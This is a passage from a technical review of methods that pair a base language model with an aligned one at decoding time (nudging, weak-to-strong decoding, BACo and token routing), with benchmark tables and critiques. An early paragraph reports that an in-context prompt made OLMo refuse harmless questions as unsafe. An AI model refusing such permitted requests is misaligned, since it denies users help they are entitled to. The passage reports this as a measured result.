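As in the proxy-tuning tests, the base models' scores are low partly because they often don't answer the question. When asked which of four people is an entrepreneur, Gemma-2-27B added Richard Branson, Steve Jobs and dozens of others to the list of options and never chose one. It scored 21.3% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is less than half the score expected from random guessing.

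Comparing nudging with in-context alignment helps show how much of the gain comes simply from getting the model to answer. In-context alignment gives the base model general instructions and three sample exchanges before the question, without using a second model. This prompt raised Gemma-2-27B's average from 12.4 to 59.8, or 82% of the improvement from nudging. It raised Llama-2-70B's average from 33.8 to 46.6, about half of nudging's improvement. But OLMo's average fell to 16.2 because the model began to treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them.

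For the two larger base models, the prompt beat nudging on general knowledge (63.9 against 57.4 for Llama-2, and 70.4 against 66.8 for Gemma-2) and on school science questions. Nudging's higher average came mostly from the puzzles and the yes-or-no tasks. The prompt's examples were meant for a general assistant, so examples of the test questions might have worked even better.

However, format also affects whether the answer is correct, not just whether it is usable. When asked for the last letter of each name in "Louise Mariano Laura Gerardo", the Gemma-2 base model answered "eooanordo". The nudged version went through the names one at a time and correctly answered "eoao". Setting out the steps evidently helped the base model do something it otherwise got wrong.

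### Larger models and mixed families

Fei and colleagues varied the sizes of the Gemma-2 base and nudging models separately on three benchmarks. A larger base model raised scores substantially, while a larger nudging model made little difference. They conclude that a model's core abilities come from pretraining and that a small aligned model is enough to bring them out.

This also suggests a limit to the method. On GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, nudged Gemma-2-27B scored 74.6%, while the large aligned model scored 85.4%. If a bigger nudging model doesn't help, the gap probably comes from the much larger part of the answer that the base model writes.

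Pairing models from different families gives more evidence about where the ability comes from.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B base alone | 6.7 | 17.7 |
| OLMo-7B aligned, alone | 14.1 | 49.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat alone | 25.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B nudged by OLMo-7B | 43.3 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B nudged by Llama-2-7B-chat | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B nudged by Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 66.8 |
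| Llama-2-70B-chat alone | 48.5 | 57.4 |

Gemma-2-27B nudged by a small Llama-2 model beat the largest Llama-2 chat model on both tests. A developer with a new base model could therefore reuse an old aligned model instead of tuning a new one. Most of this ability must have come from the base model, which scored about 70% on both tests with the in-context prompt, while the small Llama-2 model scored far lower alone.

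The choice of nudging model hardly mattered for general knowledge but made a difference of more than 30 points in arithmetic. A small aligned model may be enough, though not every one will work.

### Complex instructions and Llama-3

Fei and colleagues give an example where the method fails, an instruction to praise the user in a sentence where every word starts with Y. On its own, Llama-2-70B began well ("You are a young, yummy, yogic") but then repeated itself. The nudged version politely introduced its sentence and then wrote "You are a helpful assistant." Nudged Gemma-2 gave the same sentence. That sentence is the first line of the prompt, so the base model was probably copying it, confidently enough that it didn't trigger another nudge. The router detects only uncertainty, so it can't correct a base model that is confidently wrong. How well nudging handles long documents or instructions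 with several parts remains an open question.

Llama-3 is a more serious problem for the method. Llama-3-70B scored 39.7% on GSM8K alone and 68.5% when nudged by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the small model scored 73.3% alone. The small model alone also beat the nudged model on the two other arithmetic tests. On MMLU, the nudged model scored 66.2%, only slightly above the small model's 64.9%, while the large aligned model scored 78.4%. On school science questions, the nudged model scored 84.3%, below the base model's 89.6%.

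Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's training after pretraining, which covered mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as following instructions. On a harder mathematics test, Meta reported that the 8B aligned model scored 51.9% without worked examples, while the 70B base model scored 41.4% with them. When the aligned model is more capable, leaving most of the writing to the base model wastes that skill. Developers now commonly train for reasoning and coding after pretraining, so this is likely true of many newer models.

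### Tests on newer models

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested nudging on nine newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a 1B Llama model raised the Llama-3.1-8B base model from 11% to 58%, and a 1B Gemma model raised Gemma-2-9B from 32% to 66%. The aligned versions of the two larger models scored 87% and 86%. Nudging closed a little over 60% of the gap in each case, compared with 94% for Llama-2-70B and 86% for Gemma-2-27B in the original experiments. These scores come from only 100 questions each, and one mixed pair that scored 67% on such a sample scored 59% on the full test.

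Results varied widely between pairs of models. Nudging with a small Qwen model raised Llama-3.1-8B only to 27%, and a small Qwen model nudging a larger Qwen base model did poorly on all six benchmarks. Differences in vocabulary did not explain which pairs worked.

The pairs with the most nudging tended to score worst, and this pattern was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad word from the small model gives the base model an unfamiliar context, which makes it unsure again and triggers more nudges. However, limiting nudges to 15% of tokens lowered GSM8K scores for all four pairs they tried, so frequent nudging seems to be more a sign of a poor match than the cause of the low scores. A developer could still use it as a warning by measuring it on a few questions before running a full test.

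Their own method, BlendIn, combines the two models' probabilities at the unsure positions instead of simply accepting the small model's word. The small model's weight is roughly

$$\alpha=\frac{\hat p_{\text{aligned}}}{\hat p_{\text{base}}+\hat p_{\text{aligned}}},$$

where each $\hat p$ is that model's highest next-token probability, plus a small bonus if the base model also finds the suggested word likely. The program then picks the most likely token in the mixture. If the base model's top probability is 0.3 and the small model's is 0.9, the small model gets a weight of at least 0.75 and its word wins, just as in ordinary nudging. The two methods differ mainly when the small model is unsure as well. On the full tests, BlendIn left all three GSM8K scores unchanged and raised the others by two points at most, within the margin of error.

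*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to see where in an answer the nudges fall. Most came early, and the base model then continued with few further nudges. The paper takes this as evidence that a few stylistic words are enough to steer a base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of an aligned model.

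## Weak-to-strong decoding: an aligned opening continued by a base model

If an aligned model's help matters mostly near the start of an answer, it could write only the opening. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this weak-to-strong decoding in *Well Begun is Half Done*. A small aligned model drafts the beginning, and a much larger base model writes the rest. There is only one handover, unlike in nudging, where the aligned model can take over again. They use "alignment" to mean being helpful, honest and harmless, as rated by automatic judges.

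### The switching rule

The small model drafts up to 512 tokens. The base model then calculates the probability it assigns to each token in the draft. It can score the whole draft in one pass, which is much faster than writing it. In a timing test on 20 prompts, the combination took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long per token as the base model alone.

Switching at the first token with a high probability would be unreliable, because these probabilities fluctuate a lot from one token to the next. The program therefore averages them over a window of the last $w$ tokens:

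$$\bar p_i=\Big[\prod_{j=i-w+1}^{i} p_{\text{base}}(x_j\mid x_{<j})\Big]^{1/w}.$$

The handover point is the first token at which $\bar p_i$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$. The program discards the rest of the draft, and the base model continues from there. By default, the window is six tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.8.

The average is a geometric mean, so one unlikely token lowers it sharply. Suppose the base model gives six draft tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.20, 0.98 and 0.97. Their ordinary average is 0.83, but their geometric mean is 0.74, so the small model keeps generating. At the default settings, any token with a probability below about 26% blocks the handover until it leaves the window.

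Nudging checks how confident the base model is in its own next token, while this rule checks how well the base model predicts the small model's tokens. List numbering, set phrases and words copied from the question are easy to predict even when the text is not well aligned. Song and colleagues looked at 100 answers to see where Llama-3-70B took over. In 57 it happened inside a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and in 33 it happened during the draft's initial discussion of the question. They conclude that the base model had picked up a helpful style and could continue it. Another possibility is that structured text passes the threshold more easily.

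### Why the opening might settle the rest

A base model can plausibly continue a prompt in many ways, and only one is the answer people would prefer. Song and colleagues argue that a good opening rules out most of the others, which makes a good continuation the likely one.

They tested this with more than 700 prompts, each paired with a good response. They kept the first 100 tokens of each response, had base models write nine alternative openings of the same length, and then had the base models complete all ten. The good openings led to highly rated answers but ranked only in the middle on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. This suggests that the base models were about as likely to produce the good openings as their own, but did not favour them. The high ratings may partly reflect the choice of reward model, because the one that rated the answers had also labelled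 the good and bad responses in the dataset.

In a second test, they measured the base models' perplexity on the next 50 tokens at each token position in the good responses. Perplexity fell as the models read more, and fastest at the beginning. This fits the argument, but most text becomes easier to predict as context builds up, and they don't describe the same measurement on bad or ordinary responses.

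Comparing two models directly gives better evidence. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured the KL divergence between a DPO-tuned Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned reference at each position in an answer. The divergence was large in the first tokens and much smaller after that. They also had the tuned model write a fixed number of opening tokens and the reference model write the rest. This produced higher reward than blending the two models with a constant weight, at the same total divergence from the reference model. However, because the reference model was already instruction-tuned, it had less to gain from the opening than a base model would.

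Qi and colleagues see this pattern as a weakness of preference tuning. A model trained on only the first half of each response scored 25.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, while one trained on whole responses scored 24.9. They warn that such training can improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people want.

### Training the small model and testing the pair

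Song and colleagues made their small model, Pilot-3B, by tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct further with DPO. They collected 31,398 prompts, mostly from chatbot conversations, and left out mathematics and code. Three open models wrote the responses, and a reward model picked the better and worse ones. Two of the three were large aligned models, so this way to align a large model with little training still depends on large models that other developers have already aligned.

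The table compares the base models alone, the same models with sample exchanges in the prompt, and weak-to-strong decoding. Of the methods tested against weak-to-strong decoding, adding sample exchanges scored highest on most measures. The HH-RLHF score is the percentage of answers that a reward model preferred to reference answers on requests testing helpfulness and harmlessness. TruthfulQA counts answers that are both true and informative, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate adjusted for length.

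| Base model | Method | HH-RLHF | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Alone | 60.4 | 48.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| | Sample exchanges | 87.4 | 76.4 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| | Weak-to-strong | 96.5 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 15.9 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Alone | 58.1 | 45.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| | Sample exchanges | 84.2 | 76.5 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| | Weak-to-strong | 97.1 | 85.4 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
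| Gemma-2-27B | Alone | 47.1 | 33.4 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| | Sample exchanges | 91.6 | 80.5 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| | Weak-to-strong | 96.8 | 85.7 | 23.3 | 18.4 | 7.3 |

Weak-to-strong decoding led on all five measures for all three base models, but the comparison leaves out the small model on its own. Song and colleagues report elsewhere that Pilot-3B alone scored 43.8 on AlpacaEval 2, about twice as high as any of the combinations, including the one with the far larger Llama-3-70B. Before its extra tuning, the small model scored 20.0, roughly the same as Llama-3-70B with Pilot-3B's help. GPT-4, the benchmark's judge, may overrate a small model with a polished style, but the result still undermines the claim that the pair combines the strengths of both.

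The small model may also have written much of the text on the other tests. Answers to HH-RLHF, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench could have at most 512 tokens, the same limit as the draft, so the small model could have written an entire answer if the base model never passed the threshold. Song and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### The alignment tax

Alignment tax is the ability a model loses through preference or safety tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the safety-tuned model's score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the loss from the reference model, so it counts only what preference tuning removes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew during training as the reward rose.

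Pilot-3B showed such a tax. Its extra tuning lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 77.3% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and from 54.3% to 49.4% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The large base models lost no accuracy when they continued Pilot-3B's openings.

| Base model | GSM8K: alone | GSM8K: weak-to-strong | HumanEval: alone | HumanEval: weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
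| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.6 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

The improvements on HumanEval amount to between two and five more tasks solved, so they could easily be chance. Song and colleagues explain the lack of an alignment tax by noting that the base models' weights never change. The base models also took over early in most GSM8K answers, much sooner than on AlpacaEval 2, and so wrote most of the mathematics.

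The scheme avoids the tax, at least on these two tests, but it gives up whatever a large model would gain from tuning. The experiments include no tuned version of the large models. That gain can be substantial. In the nudging tests by Gan and colleagues, the aligned version of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on a small sample of GSM8K questions than any of these combinations.

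### How much the small model should write

Song and colleagues tested the switching rule on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K with windows of 1, 6 and 12 tokens, thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, and draft limits of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Larger windows and higher thresholds raised the AlpacaEval 2 score sharply. Raising the draft limit also helped, with diminishing gains. None of these settings made much difference on GSM8K.

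All three changes let the small model write more, which may have helped simply because the small model alone does better than the pair on AlpacaEval 2. The highest threshold tested was also the default, so the experiment doesn't show where the benefit would stop. Song and colleagues advise against an extremely strict rule because a small model can't handle the task as well as a large one. Their arithmetic scores support this, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores suggest the opposite.

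The quality of the opening matters in much the same way. Openings from Pilot-3B led to clearly better AlpacaEval 2 scores than openings from the same model before its extra tuning, but GSM8K scores were similar.

### Why images use the opposite order

Weak-to-strong decoding starts with the aligned model to remove variety, since most of the ways a base model might begin an answer are unhelpful. Sorokin and colleagues use the opposite order, starting with the base image model to keep its variety.

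Both schemes assume that early steps decide the most. The image scheme also assumes that a tuned model can still improve a picture after its composition has settled. The text scheme assumes that the rest of the response mostly requires knowledge and reasoning that the base model already has, and that the base model will keep to the style of the opening. Which model goes first depends more on the goal than on the medium. Anil and colleagues, for example, put the tuned image model first when they wanted pictures to match their prompts.

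Mistakes in the opening matter more in text, though, because the base model can't go back and correct them. Answers to the same prompt seem likely to become more alike when a preference-tuned model writes every opening, but Song and colleagues didn't measure this.

### When the difficulty comes late

A good opening is of limited use if the hardest part of an answer comes later. Song and colleagues don't break their results down by length, but one of their tests shows the problem. The base model Gemma-2-2B scored 33.6% on GSM8K alone and 39.1% with openings from Pilot-3B, which scored 77.3% by itself. Even with those openings, the base model still had to work out most of each solution.

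One of their sample answers has a similar fault. A user asked for a swimming workout of about 4,500 metres. The answer opens with a clear plan that divides the distance into a warm-up of 1,000 metres, a main set of 3,000 and a cool-down of 500. But the swims it lists for these parts add up to 1,300, 1,500 and 1,300 metres, a total of 4,100. The example doesn't mark the handover point, so either model could have made the mistakes, but the good opening evidently didn't prevent them.

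*Reasoning Relay* measured how much of a solution the better model needs to write. Working alone, a 4B Gemma model solved 68.1% of competition mathematics problems and a 1B model solved 36.3%. When the 4B model wrote the first quarter of each solution and the 1B model finished it, they solved 41.8%, closing only about a sixth of the gap between the two models. When the 4B model wrote the first three quarters, they solved 55.3%. Both models were instruction-tuned and the weaker one finished, so the experiment shows what happens when the second model lacks the necessary skill.

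*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a model's reasoning affects its conclusion more than any later step. Li and Goyal found that an irrelevant passage did the most damage when they inserted it at the start. Most models were much better at recovering when their own first paragraph, which usually just restates the question, was left in place.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested later decisions more directly in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model wrote each solution, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finished alone.

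Accuracy rose with the first few interventions and kept rising steadily with more, with no point at which a correct answer suddenly became assured. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 8% of problems. Changing about 38 tokens per solution raised this to 25%, matching one trained model, and changing about 280 raised it to 44%, matching a stronger one. On average, the models differed most at the start, with a slight increase again at the end, but individual solutions had large differences throughout.

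Qi and colleagues found that the effect of preference tuning faded after the opening, but the Qwen team found that supervised fine-tuning changed predictions across the whole response. A single early handover therefore suits preference tuning better than supervised fine-tuning.

For some skills, guiding a base model throughout its answer isn't enough. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) adjusted a base model's internal activations where it disagreed with a reasoning model about the next token, with each adjustment encouraging a particular kind of step, such as checking a result. This closed about 76% of the gap to models trained with reinforcement learning while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. It closed only 11% of the gap to models trained to imitate another model's solutions, and an opening alone would probably close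 even less.

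## BACo: token-by-token routing for varied answers

Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo) is meant for prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a holiday destination, where an aligned model tends to repeat itself. The method, described in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), switches between a base model and its aligned version as often as every word. Nudging and weak-to-strong decoding instead use an aligned model to steer a base model towards one good answer.

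They began by measuring how much the two models differ. Each model wrote ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | Distinct meanings in ten answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) introduced this method of counting in *NoveltyBench*, where two answers are different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, so the counts are only approximate. *NoveltyBench* also converts a reward model's scores to a scale from 1 to 10. If the pilot used that scale, as its figures suggest, the base model's answers scored close to the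 minimum.

A high count can therefore include a lot of nonsense. When asked to name one reputed job, the base model told a story about a film actress choosing a boy for her film, and in other answers it wrote exam exercises. The aligned model named data scientist seven times out of ten and pilot the other three. The first ten answers that Wang and colleagues list for BACo name eight different jobs, including police officer, teacher and cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant, but a later answer is "Click here for more information".

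### Choosing a model for each word

BACo uses hard switching, and its main routers are simple rules that need no training.

Two of the rules depend on how unsure the base model is. The probability rule picks the base model if its most likely token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$, and the aligned model otherwise. The entropy rule picks the base model when

$$H_t=-\sum_w p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x_{<t})\,\log p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x_{<t})$$

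is above a threshold. This entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Two other rules depend on the kind of word that comes next. One gives punctuation and formatting, such as line breaks, to the aligned model. The other gives it function words, such as "and" and "if". Base and aligned models often disagree about these tokens, which affect the form of an answer more than its ideas. The best router combines both kinds of rule. It gives punctuation and formatting to the aligned model and applies the probability rule everywhere else. (An appendix words this router differently, so that the base model would write everything except punctuation. That would make the threshold almost irrelevant and is hard to reconcile with the quality of the results.)

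Every router also follows three fixed rules. The aligned model always writes the first token, because early tokens have a large effect on the rest. The router can switch models only between words. An answer can end only where stopping is the aligned model's most likely next step. Wang and colleagues added this last rule because each model has trouble continuing the other's text. The aligned model may stop too soon, and the base model may repeat itself or produce endless lists.

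The threshold sets the balance between variety and quality. In one example, the two models use the probability rule to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. At thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, the story is almost the same as the base model's own, in which Mary and Spot go to the park. At 0.1, it is about a girl called Sarah and the golden retriever she rescued from a shelter, and it is as long and polished as the aligned model's story. The useful thresholds are low, at least in this example.

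### Why BACo and nudging treat uncertainty in opposite ways

BACo gives uncertain positions to the base model, unlike nudging, which gives them to the aligned model. In the earlier three-token example, the first token has a probability of 41% under the base model and 94% under the aligned model. With a threshold of 0.5, nudging would take the first token, the aligned model's top choice. BACo would sample from the base model, which picks one of the other two tokens 59% of the time.

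The two methods rest on different interpretations of the base model's uncertainty. Fei and colleagues attribute it to the model never having trained on assistant-style answers, and conclude that the model needs help at these positions. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that several continuations are plausible, which makes these positions good places for answers to diverge. Both interpretations can be true of the same word. A base model may be uncertain how to open a reply, and equally uncertain which city to recommend.

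The goals explain the choice. Fei and colleagues wanted one correct answer, so they had no use for variety, and a wrong turn could ruin the answer. They tested nudging by always taking the most likely token. Wang and colleagues wanted ten different answers, and the aligned model's 94% would make most of the ten alike. But the base model isn't trained to behave like an assistant, so BACo's fixed rules and punctuation rule still leave the opening, the layout and the ending to the aligned model.

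Fei and colleagues' measurements may also explain why BACo needs a low threshold. The two models mostly agree where the base model is confident, so if the base model wrote at every position where it was even slightly unsure, the result would be much like using it alone.

### Coverage and Dominance

A method's balance between variety and quality depends on its settings, so a single score can't describe it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran most methods at many settings and plotted each result by its quality and variety. They varied the threshold for BACo and nudging, and the temperature for the single models. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value above 1 flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. In the example above, a temperature of 1.45 would lower the aligned model's 94% to 84%.

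The BACo evaluation uses 11 measures of variety and two of quality, with one plot for each of the 22 pairings. Some variety measures are lexical and count differences in wording, while others are semantic and are meant to detect differences in meaning. The quality measures are a reward model's score and the answer's perplexity under the aligned model.

Two numbers summarise each plot. Coverage is the area under a method's curve after rescaling:

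$$\text{Coverage}=\int_0^1 \hat y(\hat x)\,d\hat x .$$

Here $\hat x$ is quality, scaled so that the base model is at 0 and the aligned model is at 1, both at a temperature of 1. Variety, $\hat y$, is scaled from the aligned model's level to the highest possible. A method that reached the highest possible variety at every level of quality would score 1. The calculation ignores results with lower quality than the base model or less variety than the aligned model.

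Dominance is a method's share of the Pareto frontier, the set of results from all methods that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other. A method with high Dominance often gives the best available trade-off, whereas high Coverage means that a method does well over a wide range of settings.

The averages come from NoveltyBench's short prompts, WildChat, and a story-writing task called Narrative-Discourse.

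| Measure | Data | Base | Aligned | Nudging | BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Average | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.261 | 0.403 |
| | NoveltyBench | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.474 |
| | WildChat | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| | Stories | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 |
| Dominance | Average | 14.3% | 39.0% | 9.6% | 32.7% |
| | NoveltyBench | 11.4% | 28.6% | 7.2% | 39.9% |
| | WildChat | 4.4% | 44.1% | 13.5% | 38.0% |
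| | Stories | 27.2% | 44.4% | 8.1% | 20.3% |

BACo had the highest Coverage on all three. Its average was 0.142 higher than nudging's, or 54% more area. Nudging came close on WildChat, although it was not designed to produce variety.

The paper's headline result is a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality, but the paper doesn't explain how this was calculated. The figure matches the difference between BACo's Coverage on NoveltyBench (0.474) and nudging's average over all three datasets (0.261). If it was calculated this way, it compares scores from different sets of prompts, and 0.142 is the fairer figure.

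The aligned model had higher average Dominance than BACo, 39.0% against 32.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to high temperatures, which inflate the lexical measures by making the aligned model write long, poor text full of unusual words. The averages support this explanation, since the aligned model led on lexical variety, 49.0% to 24.9%, while BACo led on semantic variety, 40.5% to 29.2%. It fits the stories less well, because there the aligned model also led on semantic variety, 41.2% to 24.2%. The aligned model's higher average may also come partly from how Dominance divides up the frontier. Dominance credits each result with the stretch reaching halfway to its neighbours, so an isolated result at one extreme can earn a large share.

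The results also vary by model family. With Olmo2-7B on NoveltyBench, BACo had the highest Dominance, at 44.0%, but its Coverage of 0.236 was below nudging's 0.281.

BACo's advantage also holds on tasks where correctness can be checked. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, its solutions were more varied than the aligned model's at similar accuracy. In some settings, at least one of its ten attempts was correct on 90% of problems, though that is a lenient measure for anyone who needs a single answer. BACo also produced more variety at the same accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

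### How much the router matters

Wang and colleagues compared the routers on NoveltyBench, including one that picks the base model at random with probability $\gamma$. They also tried asking another language model whether the next word had several valid options and whether the base model's suggestion was acceptable. The Dominance figures in this table compare the routers only with each other.

| Router | Lexical Coverage | Semantic Coverage | Overall Coverage | Overall Dominance |
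|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.451 | 21.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.302 | 0.254 | 0.278 | 1.6% |
| Probability | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.415 | 6.7% |
| Function words | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.401 | 4.0% |
| Probability and function words | 0.435 | 0.406 | 0.421 | 17.6% |
| Entropy and punctuation | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 17.5% |
| Probability and punctuation | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.474 | 31.0% |

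Random routing did surprisingly well, with higher overall Coverage than every router except the best one and a near-tie with the best on lexical variety. Wang and colleagues argue that random routing mostly adds superficial differences in wording. Their strongest evidence is that it contributed nothing to the frontier on semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly the probability spreads across the groups.

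However, averaged over all the semantic measures, random routing had higher Coverage than the probability rule or the function-word rule alone. Much of BACo's gain therefore seems to come simply from mixing a base model with an aligned one. A good router adds a smaller improvement, mainly on the semantic measures. Every router here, including the random one, benefits from the fixed rules about openings, word boundaries and endings, so the comparison can't show how much those rules contribute.

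The base model appears to be essential. When Wang and colleagues used the best router with two aligned models from the Llama family, Coverage fell from 0.474 to 0.014. The aligned 8B model alone reached 0.200 when they varied its temperature. This pair offered little variety, but two aligned models from different developers might differ more.

A base model and its aligned version can also be combined without switching between them during generation. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) build one network from the lower layers of an aligned model and the upper layers of its base, with no further training. Changing the layer where the two parts meet adjusts the balance between variety and quality. In most cases the merged models' outputs varied more in meaning than the aligned model's, and in most settings merging gave a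 better trade-off than changing the temperature.

### What the human study compared

Four computer science students who knew about language models, though the paper calls them experts, rated answers to 20 prompts from NoveltyBench and 20 from WildChat. For each prompt they saw three answers from BACo and three from the aligned model. They scored each answer from 1 to 5, chose the more varied set and picked the most creative answer.

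Wang and colleagues first adjusted the aligned model and BACo to have almost equal automatic quality scores, 5.93 and 5.85. The raters still scored BACo higher, by 4.04 to 2.83 on NoveltyBench and 3.83 to 3.44 on WildChat. They agreed closely on quality, with a correlation of 0.82.

The likely reason is the temperature Wang and colleagues used for the aligned model, which was 1.45 in the example they publish. In that example, a 74-year-old woman in Corfu wants an email inviting her boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. Two of the aligned model's three versions begin well and then break down into strings of unrelated words. Its versions scored 4.5, 2.8 and 3.5, while BACo's scored 4.8, 4.3 and 4.3.

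In the pilot, the aligned model earned a reward of 7.62 at its ordinary settings. Lowering that to match BACo's score of about 5.9 probably meant raising the temperature until some answers became incoherent. The study therefore shows that BACo is a better way to get variety than a very high temperature, but not that people prefer BACo's answers to the aligned model's in normal use, where the aligned model would get the higher automatic score.

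The result also casts doubt on the reward model, which gave nearly equal average scores to two sets of answers that people rated more than a point apart on NoveltyBench. It may score long answers too highly when they start well and end in gibberish. If so, the automatic results probably overrate the aligned model at high temperatures, and BACo's real advantage over it is larger than the one Coverage measures. But the same fault makes the reward model's scores for BACo less trustworthy, because BACo's text also mixes fluent passages with unlikely words.

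Raters found BACo's answers more varied in 79.0% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 63.9% on WildChat. Gibberish may have affected these figures too, because raters were told to choose the other set if one was too garbled to judge. Raters also agreed much less about variety than about quality. On WildChat, BACo won 73.2% of comparisons on variety of format but only 58.4% on variety of content, and with so few prompts the content result could be due to chance. BACo had the most creative answer for 79.6% of NoveltyBench prompts and 61.8% of WildChat prompts.

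Wang and colleagues also compared BACo with a more reasonable baseline, two common ways of sampling from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that exclude very unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. With a threshold of 0.2, BACo matched min-p's average reward of 8.08. By their measure of similarity between answers to the same prompt, 15% of BACo's output was clearly different (a similarity below 0.6), compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. BACo increased variety without lowering the automatic score, but most of its answers were still alike.

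### Less variety later in the answer, and early endings

With the best router, the base model writes most at the start of an answer and less as it continues, and switching between the models also becomes less frequent. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on all three datasets and suggest that the base model becomes more confident as the text gets longer. They think the pattern suits stories, which can introduce different characters early but need to stay consistent later. It suits lists less well, because the fifth suggestion should be as free to vary as the first. The researchers propose a threshold that changes with position as future work.

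When the threshold heavily favours the base model, answers more often end too soon. One of ten jokes consisted only of "Here's one for ya." After one model produced that unusual opening, the other probably gave stopping the highest probability. The rule that only the aligned model can end an answer doesn't prevent this, since that model may be likely to stop after text it would not have written. Wang and colleagues see some benefit in early endings, because they can cut off an answer before it becomes repetitive or incoherent. A program can usually detect the failures by their length and generate a new answer with little extra computation.

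## Switch Generation: a trained model chooses who writes next

BACo's routers are fixed rules, and a random rule did nearly as well as the best of them. A trained model can make the choice instead. Early versions of this approach choose a model for each token. The later Switch Generation chooses one for every 50 tokens and learns from the scores of the finished answers.

### Sending facts to the base model

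In *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024) try to reduce factual errors in chat models. Random sampling does little harm in most of a sentence, but it can produce the wrong date or the wrong height for a mountain. They call such words critical tokens, and most are names, numbers, dates and places.

Llama-2-70B-chat generated the training data by writing questions about Wikipedia articles, answering them, and listing the critical words in its own answers. About 11% of tokens were critical. The answers didn't need to be right, because a date counts as critical even if it is wrong. A 13B model trained on these labels classified tokens with 83% accuracy.

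During generation, the aligned model samples a token and the classifier checks whether it is critical. If so, the program replaces it with the base model's most likely token. The base model's prompt includes five sample questions and answers as examples of the kind of text to continue.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy from 82.5% to 88.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from real web searches, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 51.9%. Little of the gain came from avoiding random sampling, since the chat model scored only 83.3% and 46.7% when it always took its most likely token. Replacing the classifier with a simpler rule, which used the base model wherever the next token was uncertain, achieved about half the gain.

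However, the 70B base model scored even higher on its own, with 91.4% on TriviaQA and 52.7% on Natural Questions. The combination's advantage is that it gives most of this knowledge in a normal chat answer. The gain also shrank in smaller models. With Llama-2-7B, the method scored 63.9 for factual accuracy in biographies, against 63.8 for the chat model without sampling.

Jin and colleagues warn that their method would no longer be useful if newer kinds of tuning stopped harming recall. That may already have happened in some models. The aligned Llama tested on PopQA scored twice as high as its base, although the base model was given no sample questions to help it.

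### Learning the choice from text

A classifier of this kind learns what a fact looks like, not which model would write it better. Co-LLM, an early router that learns the choice itself, comes from Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*. A small model writes by default and can hand any token to an assistant. During training, the probability of the next token is a mixture,

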